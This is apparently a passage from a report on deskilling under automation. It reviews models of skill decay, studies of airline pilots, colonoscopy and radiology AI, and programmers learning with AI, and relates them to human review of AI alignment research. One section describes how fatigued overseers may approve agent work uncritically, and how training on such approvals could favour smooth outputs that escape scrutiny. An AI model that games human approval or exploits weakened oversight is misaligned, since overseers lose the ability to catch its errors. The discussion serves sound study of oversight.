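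Krakauer's model has the same two outcomes, and in it dependence is hard to reverse. A well-trained person stays competent until the tool is available about 87% of the time, but someone who has become dependent recovers only if availability drops below about 38%. An untrained person becomes dependent once availability reaches roughly 38%. Krakauer concludes that students should learn programming before they use coding agents. The thresholds depend on the parameters Krakauer chose, and the evidence for two stable outcomes is indirect. Still, both models are a reason to set practice time in advance, because people who decide week by week will tend to practise least when they have fallen furthest behind the AI.

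### Better AI, weaker reviewers

An organization can also have sensible reasons to let its staff lose skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization that uses an automated checker to find errors and pays to keep its staff in practice in case the checker becomes unavailable. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to find while it is working, so practice brings less benefit and the organization pays for less of it.

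In their simulation, an organization with a weak checker kept up all its practice. It caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when the checker first failed. With a much better checker, the organization dropped routine practice altogether. It caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when the checker failed. Retraining began at once and closed most of the gap within ten periods.

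The percentages come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose. The effect also depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes, and some tools make expert interpretation more valuable instead. The organization's choice is also reasonable on average, since across periods when the checker worked and periods when it failed, it missed 8.8% of errors with the better checker and 15.0% with the weak one. The choice is bad only if errors during a failure are especially harmful, as they could be when a company is assessing whether a new model is safe.

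In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) reach a conclusion close to Bainbridge's final irony by modelling how workers learn. In their model, workers learn little from an AI that never works, because it gives them no useful output to learn from, or from one that never fails, because they never have to step in. The most a worker can learn in one period is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the chance that the AI works. This limit is highest when the AI works half the time, and falls to about one twenty-fifth of that when the AI works 99% of the time.

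### Does overseeing AI agents degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it may repeatedly ask for permission to continue. People get tired and approve without much thought, or rely on shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. They also have fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives themselves. As a result, they understand less of what the agent is doing and become less able to find out, so their approval means less.

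Training could make this worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users react. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which encourage even less scrutiny. Bowkis and colleagues had already warned that training for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss. In the loop Mitchell and colleagues describe, reviewers also miss more errors over time. They present this as a possibility, not an observed effect.

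Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user is expected to authorize. Clearer explanations and better logs would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because people need judgment to use an explanation well, and explanations can create trust that the agent hasn't earned. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that expecting better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary assumes advances no one has yet demonstrated. For alignment research, that expectation is also circular, because people need to assess the research before they can know that the AI is well aligned.

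The slogan combines several problems that Gan and Gan keep separate. A reviewer may have lost track of the current situation, may defer too readily to the machine, or may no longer have the skill to find the error. Only the last is deskilling, since rest or a better display might fix the first, and an overly trusting reviewer may still find the flaw when made to look. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns fatigue and overreliance, including developers' own accounts of losing focus. For effects on thinking itself, they rely partly on studies of other activities, such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

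It is also unclear whether overseeing itself erodes skill. In the practice model, skill fades because people stop doing hands-on work, so a reviewer who still did that work one day a week would lose much less. Mitchell and colleagues seem to accept this, since their remedies include regular work without AI.

### Where research differs from a control room

Some of Bainbridge's difficulties are milder in research. A plant operator may have seconds to act, but a reviewer of an alignment study usually has hours or weeks, and can read the background, rerun an analysis or ask a colleague. Bainbridge observed that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display may not apply to reading a paper. A researcher whose skills have faded may even have time to relearn them, as the typists did. If not, a company can delay the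 decision, which Gan and Gan count as an alternative to keeping expertise in reserve.

But reviewers have that much time only if there isn't too much to review. Reviewing the 1,601 methods from the August study at four hours each would take one person about three years. People also have to finish relearning before the decision is due. In an example from Gan and Gan, people lose 10% of their capability each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay good enough until then, they have to start 37% above the level they need.

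Research is also harder to supervise than plant control because its errors may never be noticed. A fault in a plant eventually shows up in a temperature or a pressure, even if the controller masks it for a while. A false conclusion about a model's honesty can go undetected for years. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, the broken probe gave the reading that everyone hoped for. So there may be no clear moment for people to take over. They have to discover that something is wrong while everything seems to be going well, which takes their full skill in ordinary weeks as well as in emergencies.

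Silent errors also make it harder to learn. The operators Bainbridge described learned by acting and seeing the result. A reviewer who approves a flawed study and never hears about the flaw can't learn from it, and may become more confident in a bad habit. Reviewing work whose faults never come to light could therefore teach much less per hour than debugging an experiment that visibly fails.

Finally, an alignment researcher can remember everything and still fall behind, because the models and methods keep changing. A plant may run in much the same way for years, so an operator who remembers how to control it still has a useful skill. In the practice model, changes in the field would act like faster forgetting. If they made another 1% of a researcher's skill obsolete each week, eight hours of practice would sustain a skill level of 0.73 instead of 0.80, and only if those hours went into current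 methods. Expertise also becomes harder to pass on, because some of what senior researchers learned from the failures of earlier models will no longer apply.

Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies suits a changing field. Knowing the quirks of one training program may be useless within a year, but the habit of asking what a number measures should stay useful much longer.

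## What happened to pilots' skills under cockpit automation

Some of the most direct measurements of fading skill come from pilots, and researchers began making them before computers flew most of an airliner's route. In an experiment published in 1971, Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer taught people to fly a simulator by its instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. They could still control the aircraft nearly as well as before. Some losses were statistically significant, but none was large enough to matter in real flying. They had forgotten considerably more of the procedures, the sequences of steps that a flight requires.

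The learners in this experiment were apparently 26 undergraduates, though later accounts sometimes call them pilots. This description comes from *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972), which summarizes what appears to be the same experiment from a 1960 report. After four hours of classes, the students flew one 50-minute mission a day, five or ten in total. Four months later, their mistakes in procedures had increased by an amount equal to 20.1% of all possible mistakes in the five-mission group and 16.5% in the ten-mission group. The experiment therefore shows how beginners forget, and it tested memory for steps more than the ability to work out what has gone wrong.

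### Sixteen pilots without their computers

People now worry that airline pilots lose skills even while flying regularly, because computers do the work that used to keep them in practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots. On average, the pilots had flown 17,844 hours, including 623 in the past year.

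A 747 has several layers of automation. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director is a display that shows a pilot flying by hand which way to steer. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg. In a simulator, Casner and colleagues had the pilots fly first with all the automation on, then by hand with the flight director, and then by hand without it. In a separate test, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer.

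The pilots' hand control was mostly intact. While arriving at the airport without autopilot or flight director, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They strayed more than 300 feet from five of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They had more trouble with the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In the paper's table, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots without the flight director and two of 32 with it, but the paper's text reverses the comparison.

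Navigation went much worse. Only one pilot flew the whole sequence without a navigation error. Seven of the 16 missed the missed-approach point, the place where a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing. Four had not set the final course printed on their chart and flew at least two nautical miles to one side of the point. The other three announced reaching it at least three miles too early or too late. Six pilots then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

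The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it. Their errors came from not checking the chart, not working out where they were and not preparing for the next step. Four pilots read a lower altitude aloud from the chart but never started the descent.

These numbers probably overstate the danger on a real flight. The second pilot in the simulator, who was working with the experimenters, carried out instructions but did not point out mistakes. The airport was also unfamiliar to most of the pilots. Casner and colleagues give no comparable error counts for navigation with the computer on, so the results don't show how many of the errors came from losing the computer.

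### Noticing a fault without finding it

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument faults, then introduced three such faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Hidden fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind the true altitude | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
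| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

When an altimeter was faulty, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, which were working. Seven of those 11 strayed from their altitude, as did all five who didn't check. Checking helped, but some pilots checked too late or kept following the faulty altimeter.

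The airspeed fault was harder because no airspeed indicator in the cockpit was right. Half the pilots got two or fewer stall warnings before they solved the problem, and the others got four to 13. A pilot near a stall normally lowers the nose and adds power. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power.

During the rest of the session, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts made up 20% of the answers when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, which means that differences in unrelated thoughts could statistically account for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. With only 16 pilots, this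 correlation is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.83. Unrelated thoughts had a stronger correlation, 0.76, with the number of stall warnings.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the skill of doing it themselves. That is plausible, but pilots whose minds wander may always have been less careful navigators, or may have been distracted when they made the error. The experiment measured thoughts and errors on the same day, so it can't distinguish a lost skill from a lapse of attention.

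Practice with instrument faults had no obvious benefit. Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that in such training pilots rehearse a few familiar failures and don't learn to handle unfamiliar ones. But groups of seven and nine are so small that the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

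### Does thinking really fade faster than handling?

Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots retain manual control better than the cognitive skills of manual flight. The pilots' scores alone can't establish this, because avoiding a navigation error may be harder than holding an altitude. The pilots had also practised the two skills unequally. Eleven at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but none practised navigating by beacons alone.

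The conclusion is more believable because only two pilots practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet the group still flew fairly well that way. The students in Mengelkoch's experiment also kept their control skills better than their procedures after four months without practising either. The larger reviews of forgetting also found greater losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

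Gardlin and Sitterley argue that the steps of a procedure are easier to forget because they usually have less order connecting them than the movements of a continuous task. They reject the idea that these are two kinds of task, so the difference in forgetting may have little to do with whether a skill is mental or manual. If they are right, people may keep mental skills longer when they understand how the steps fit together.

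### Hand-flying gets rusty too

Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large errors, so they could have missed smaller losses of control. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) used finer measures and a harder task. The 66 participants flew Boeing 737s for a British low-cost airline. Each pilot flew a simulated approach in a crosswind with one engine dead and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director, then had to abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway. Ebbatson and colleagues published the experiment in a journal in 2010.

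An examiner rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak, although all of them had just passed an annual check. Total flying hours did not predict how well pilots did, but those who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept a steadier speed on the test approach. After controlling for total hours, the correlation between recent hand-flown approaches and variation in speed was −0.44, which would account for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in this variation. Years of hand-flying earlier in a career were somewhat related to how smoothly pilots moved the controls, but not to how accurately the aircraft followed its path.

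Ebbatson concludes that a strong background may not protect pilots who haven't practised recently. But pilots have some choice about how often they fly by hand, and those who do it well may choose to do it more often. Ebbatson also tested many measures, so some of the weaker associations are probably due to chance.

Other comparisons also suggest some loss of manual skill. Ebbatson describes a 1995 experiment that compared pilots of two versions of the same jet. Those used to the more automated cockpit held their course less accurately. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a hand-flown approach, and long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse. The pilots were randomly selected, so this result is less likely than most to be skewed by only confident pilots volunteering. These findings are compatible with Casner's finding that few pilots made serious control errors,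 because a pilot can be noticeably rusty and still stay within limits.

The lowest scores come from Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), which the US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cites in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of aviation regulators. Thirty US airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers in a simulator without a briefing, flight director, autothrottle or computer map. An examiner graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Their average grades ranged from 2.4 for holding (circling in a set pattern until cleared to continue) to 3.2 for takeoff.

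All 30 pilots had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a similar set of maneuvers using only basic instruments. About four in five also agreed that their instrument skills had declined. Most seem to have known that their skills had declined, but not by how much.

Holding requires pilots to keep track of position and timing, so its low grade fits the idea that cognitive skills fade faster. But lack of practice could also explain the grade, since pilots hardly ever fly a hold without a computer but often take off using basic instruments. Unlike *Flying the Needles*, Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of large, mostly long-haul aircraft and pilots of smaller ones. The sample of 30 pilots may have been too small to detect one, or the large-aircraft pilots' longer experience with older cockpits may have made up for fewer landings.

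### Newer measurements

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at which mental skills fade. It compared eight pilots who were still current with eight who had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles while the researchers recorded what the pilot said and did.

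Pilots who had been away longest collected information, combined it and made estimates slightly less often. These skills seemed to suffer more from time away than predicting, planning and communicating. These pilots kept their local knowledge, such as where the high ground lies around Phoenix. Knowledge of how the automatic systems work and interact was among the first things to fade, so people who supervise a machine may need to refresh their knowledge of how it works.

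The groups differed less than one might expect. Half of all the pilots had trouble entering and verifying a holding pattern in the computer, regardless of how long they had been away from flying. The ranking of skills is tentative because each group had eight pilots and the analysis was largely qualitative. The experiment measured the effect of not flying at all, which may differ from the effect of flying with automation.

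Recent reports also describe poor hand-flying in everyday operations. At a 2025 conference, the training specialist Sunjoo Advani described flight data from one airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after switching off the autopilot on approach (Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025)). This suggests imperfect technique, but without earlier data from the same airline, it doesn't show a decline.

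### Why accidents can't settle the question

Two crashes often come up in discussions of pilots' lost skills. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the Airbus A330 stalled, and the crew never recovered from the stall. All 228 people on board died. In July 2013, Asiana flight 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco. According to the Office of Inspector General, US investigators found that the crew had misunderstood the automation, let the speed drop through poor monitoring and failed to abandon the landing properly.

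Both crashes show that pilots can fail badly when automation stops doing what they expect, but not that these pilots had once been able to do better. French investigators noted that the Air France copilots had no training in hand-flying at high altitude, which suggests never-skilling at least as much as deskilling. The Asiana crew misunderstood the automation, which is a different problem from losing the ability to fly without it.

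Accidents are a poor sample because they leave out the crews who coped. Ebbatson mentions another A330 whose computer suddenly pitched the nose down in 2008. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand. Researchers can't tell from such events whether pilots are losing skill unless they know how often crews face them and how many recover.

Practice can also distort incident records. Ebbatson found that in several British incidents, pilots switched off the automation on approach and then flew badly, often shortly before they were due for a simulator check. Pilots who practise flying by hand have more chances to make manual errors, so they may appear in incident reports more often than pilots who never practise.

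Reviews of many accidents don't show clearly whether automation weakened pilots' handling skills either. One review found a "skill-based error" in 63.6% of US airline accidents from 1990 to 1996, but that category includes lapses such as poor instrument scanning as well as poor handling. The share also stayed fairly steady over the seven years. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because automation prevents many other kinds of accidents and so changes the mix of those that remain.

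Simulator experiments avoid some of these problems, since every pilot faces the same situation. But none of the airline studies described here measured its pilots' skills before they moved to automated aircraft. Casner and colleagues relied on pilots' memories of their early training, and three of the 16 did not recall much training in diagnosing instrument faults. A poor result from one of those three might not mean that the pilot had lost any skill. Volunteers may also be more confident than average. If so, pilots' skills in general could be worse than the experiments found.

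### From the cockpit to research review

Casner's pilots had the most trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what should come next, and working out why two readings disagreed. Reviewing alignment research is much closer to these tasks than to holding a wing level, so the pilots' better results for manual control should give research laboratories little reassurance.

When the altimeter was faulty, many pilots failed to look promptly at a second instrument and believe it. A reviewer of Google's training run had to make a similar check by comparing the model's vocabulary with its finished solutions. Reviewers need practice both in noticing odd results and in choosing an independent measurement and acting on what it shows.

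The 16 pilots had flown hundreds of hours in the past year, much of it while a computer navigated, yet 15 of them made a navigation error without it. This suggests that watching a reliable system provides little practice, and that an hour of reviewing AI research might replace only a small part of an hour of hands-on work. But a reviewer who reworks part of an analysis before reading the AI's answer does more of the task than a pilot who glances at a map, and may keep more of the skill.

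Ebbatson's result is also a reason not to rely on senior researchers' past experience, though it concerned physical control, and nobody has tested whether recent practice matters as much in research. A similar loss of skill would also be harder to measure in researchers. Casner and colleagues could count pilots' errors in the simulator because they knew the right altitude and heading.

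## What happened to doctors' skills after they used AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back out while inspecting the lining. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can remove many of them during the procedure. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. It is almost as good a measure of skill as a pilot's simulator results, and it comes from doctors' ordinary work. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

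During the examination, detection software draws a box on the camera's picture around anything that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the lining. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with such software and 36.7% without it. When the software is off, doctors work alone with the same equipment and the same kind of patient, so their detection rate measures unaided performance directly, without an artificial test. The rate is meaningful only as an average across patients, because many patients have no adenomas and nobody counts the ones a doctor overlooks. It also depends on the mix of patients, since adenomas are more common in men and older people.

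### Nineteen experienced doctors in Poland

In late 2021, four Polish centers installed detection software for a trial of colonoscopy with and without AI. From then on, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) uses the centers' records to compare how well the doctors did on the days without AI with how well they did in the months before they had it.

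The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each center after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practiced for almost 28 years on average.

The share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centers, and only four of the doctors improved.

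### What else changed that winter

The trial randomized which days doctors had AI, but that doesn't help compare the two periods, because every doctor in the study got the software at about the same time and no similar group went without it. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate.

Quite a lot changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. The second group of unaided patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but was also slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62).

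Age alone can't explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. To lower the overall rate by six points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by nearly 30 percentage points, far more than the small change in median age suggests. A bigger worry is that patients may have been examined for different reasons, because the records lacked a reason for 35% of patients before the doctors used AI and 40% after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which doctors found sizable polyps in 56% of patients being followed up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came with symptoms. An unrecorded shift in the reasons for examination could therefore change the rate considerably.

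Zhou also points out that the Polish study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. A doctor who hurries will see less even if their skill hasn't declined.

Another objection is that the study's other measures did not clearly fall. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. The drop missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because the count varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did hold steady at about 0.06 per procedure, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. That is also consistent with a loss of skill if the doctors were overlooking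 only small growths, which are harder to see.

UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* concludes that the best performers declined the most. The two centers that started highest, at 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points, while the other two started at about 22% and fell by roughly one and four points. Budzyń and colleagues warn that this could be regression to the mean, since a center that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three. That could explain why the best centers fell furthest, but it less easily explains why the four together got worse, since nobody had picked them for their good results.

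The hardest result to explain is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI, though that difference could be chance. In an earlier randomized trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the Polish doctors to about 34%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomized trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors who use it get worse at working without it, which lowers detection in the comparison group. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the doctors did no better with AI than before it arrived. A change in the patients or the pace of work would lower detection both with and without AI, and seems at least as likely.

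### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if the software caused the fall, it would be odd if these doctors had forgotten how to find adenomas. They had decades of experience and still did almost half of their diagnostic procedures without AI. The number of unaided procedures in the study fell only from 795 to 648. No research on forgetting suggests that experts lose a fifth of their performance in three months while practicing that much.

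A change in attention is a better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the screen when detection software was running. A doctor who has learned to wait for the software to draw a box on the screen may keep waiting when the software is off.

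Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose a more benign interpretation they call skill reallocation. When software looks for polyps, doctors may put more effort into exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. This division of labor is sensible as long as the software is on and correct. Budzyń's team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only proper trials could show whether the effect was real.

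Doctors who have merely stopped looking carefully may need only a reason to start again, not months of practice.

### Two studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single center from 2021 to 2023. The center had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms, so the doctors worked both with and without it throughout. The analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 patients. Half of the patients were examined with AI, and the researchers matched them with similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was installed got better at detecting them without AI. The other doctors showed no clear improvement or decline.

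Three years is a more convincing period than three months, but it brings its own difficulty, which Pedersen and colleagues point out. Doctors may improve with experience anyway. With no group of doctors who never used AI, the study can't rule out that AI slowed their improvement, which would be a loss even though nobody's rate went down. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result as reassuring, but notes that developers of the software were among the researchers and that the study left out beginners. (It also describes the fall in Poland as worst among less experienced doctors. The Polish study had none.)

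The matching appears to have been imperfect. The doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the patients they examined without AI and 16 in the equally large group they examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team attributes this difference mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, since the cancers averaged about two centimeters across and were hard to miss with or without AI. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the two groups were not fully alike.

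Pedersen's trial is better suited to the question because it took the AI away again. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

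| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but as far as anyone can tell, it neither improved nor harmed their skills afterwards. Their overall rate kept more than half of the gain, but this comes from a change in how many procedures each doctor did. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If each doctor had gone back to their original rate, the new mix would have produced an overall rate of 35.8%, almost exactly what Pedersen found. The odds ratio that allows for differences between doctors is 1.03, close to the 1 that would mean no change.

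For the experienced doctors, the group comparable to Budzyń's, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Pedersen and colleagues correctly conclude that they observed no deskilling, but the interval does not rule out a substantial loss. A detection rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.283/0.717, or 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76, the lower end of the interval, gives odds of 0.30, or a detection rate of about 23%. The trial is therefore compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the six in Poland, and also with a small improvement. The Polish and Norwegian intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a moderate loss would fit both.

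The two studies also counted different things. Budzyń's team counted adenomas of any size and left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous. Pedersen's team counted only polyps that doctors judged by eye to be at least 5 millimeters, including serrated ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which detection software mainly helped doctors find more small adenomas. If doctors come to rely on software most for small growths, those are the ones they would miss without it, and Pedersen's measure leaves out the smallest.

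The Norwegian experts also got no measurable benefit from the software. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked it and used it half-heartedly. Doctors who ignore a tool aren't likely to become dependent on it, so these experts' steady results are weak evidence about doctors who rely on one.

Timing may also explain some of the difference. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect, if real, may wear off after doctors stop using AI. A dip of a few weeks could easily go unnoticed in the average for the last phase, which took months.

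### Radiologists who reread their own scans

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for a temporary dip in skill. The study used 980 chest scans that three senior radiologists had read before they had AI. The radiologists then used AI for about 26 months to look for nodules, which are small spots in the lungs. After they stopped, each reread their own old scans unaided, and again after three months without AI.

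In their original reports, the doctors had noted at least one nodule in 37.8% of scans. Just after they stopped using AI, this fell to 26.5%, but three months later it was 43.2%. Most of the difference came from nodules of 5 millimeters or less. The doctors read the same scans each time, so a change in patients can't explain the fall, though it might explain the one in Poland.

But nobody established which nodules were really there. A radiologist who reports fewer may be missing some or may have become stricter about what counts, possibly after two years of seeing an AI mark harmless specks. The original readings were part of normal patient care, while the later ones used the images alone. By the third reading, the radiologists had also seen each scan twice before. They ended well above their starting point, which suggests that something other than skill affected their results. Wu and colleagues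 studied only three radiologists, so their findings justify looking for a dip in the first weeks after AI is withdrawn, but not much more.

Other radiology experiments measure how people perform while using AI, not what happens to their skills afterward, but one of them bears on attention. Sánchez describes a test in which ten British readers of breast scans examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The test contained far more AI errors than a clinic would, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The readers had not lost the ability to see these cancers, since they caught more of them when they worked alone and the absence of a prompt could not suggest that nothing was there.

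### Spotting a growth and spotting a bad study

The evidence so far gives some reason to worry that experienced doctors lose skills after using AI, but it doesn't settle whether they do. Doctors in Poland had lower unaided detection rates after AI was introduced, but nobody knows how much of the drop AI caused. None of these studies shows a lasting loss, and the ones that found no loss couldn't have ruled out a moderate one. A trial that randomly assigned doctors, rather than patients or days, to work with or without AI for a year would provide much better evidence.

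Less is known about never-skilling. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomized trials with 3,158 patients, AI helps trainees find more adenomas while they use it. It is still unknown whether people who train with AI end up as competent without it. The trial in Norway doesn't answer this, because even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

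Alignment research is also a different kind of work from finding polyps, which mostly takes careful looking. A doctor can check the software's suggestion in seconds by looking at the spot inside the box, but checking a conclusion requires doing much of the reasoning behind it. Sánchez suggests this is one reason AI has helped doctors more with detection than with diagnosis. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult the language model GPT-4 on difficult written cases had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the doctors failed to benefit, but they may not have been able to tell when to believe GPT-4.

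Properly checking an AI's conclusion should therefore give a researcher more practice than a doctor gets from glancing at a box, but the effort also makes the check tempting to skip.

Alignment researchers are probably more likely to show the same lapses of attention than the same detection rates. A researcher who knows that an AI monitor has passed a study is in much the same position as the breast-scan readers when no prompt appeared. The researcher would be most likely to miss inconspicuous flaws, like the test-set leak or the probe that read the wrong point in Zhou and Tao's experiment.

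Research labs would struggle to notice a decline like the one in Poland. Detecting that fall of six percentage points took more than 1,400 broadly similar procedures, and the estimate was still quite uncertain. A senior researcher may review only a few dozen studies a year, all different.

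## What AI assistance does to programmers, accountants and learners

The pilots and doctors had years of experience before anyone tested them without their tools. People who learn a job with AI from the start face a different risk, called never-skilling, in which they never develop the skills at all. Most experiments on never-skilling have used programmers and students.

News reports often confuse never learning a skill (never-skilling) with losing one (deskilling), and confuse both with keeping a skill but making less effort once the tool is gone. All three can lower scores on a test taken without AI. Telling them apart requires knowing what people could do before using AI and how soon afterward they took the test.

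### Programmers who learned with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested for never-skilling in 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had programmed in Python for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two small features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Both groups could search the web (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

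The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though Anthropic, which sponsored the research, describes it as scoring 17% lower. The estimated effect is 0.74 standard deviations, but the study had so few participants that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance. Several of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

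The gap was largest on questions about diagnosing errors. Engineers without AI made more mistakes while working, including some about how Trio works, and Anthropic suspects that fixing these mistakes taught them to diagnose errors. A researcher whose agents debug every training run may miss similar lessons. Concern about oversight was one reason for the study. DevClass (2026) quotes a warning that supervising ever more capable AI gets harder "if humans have weaker capabilities".

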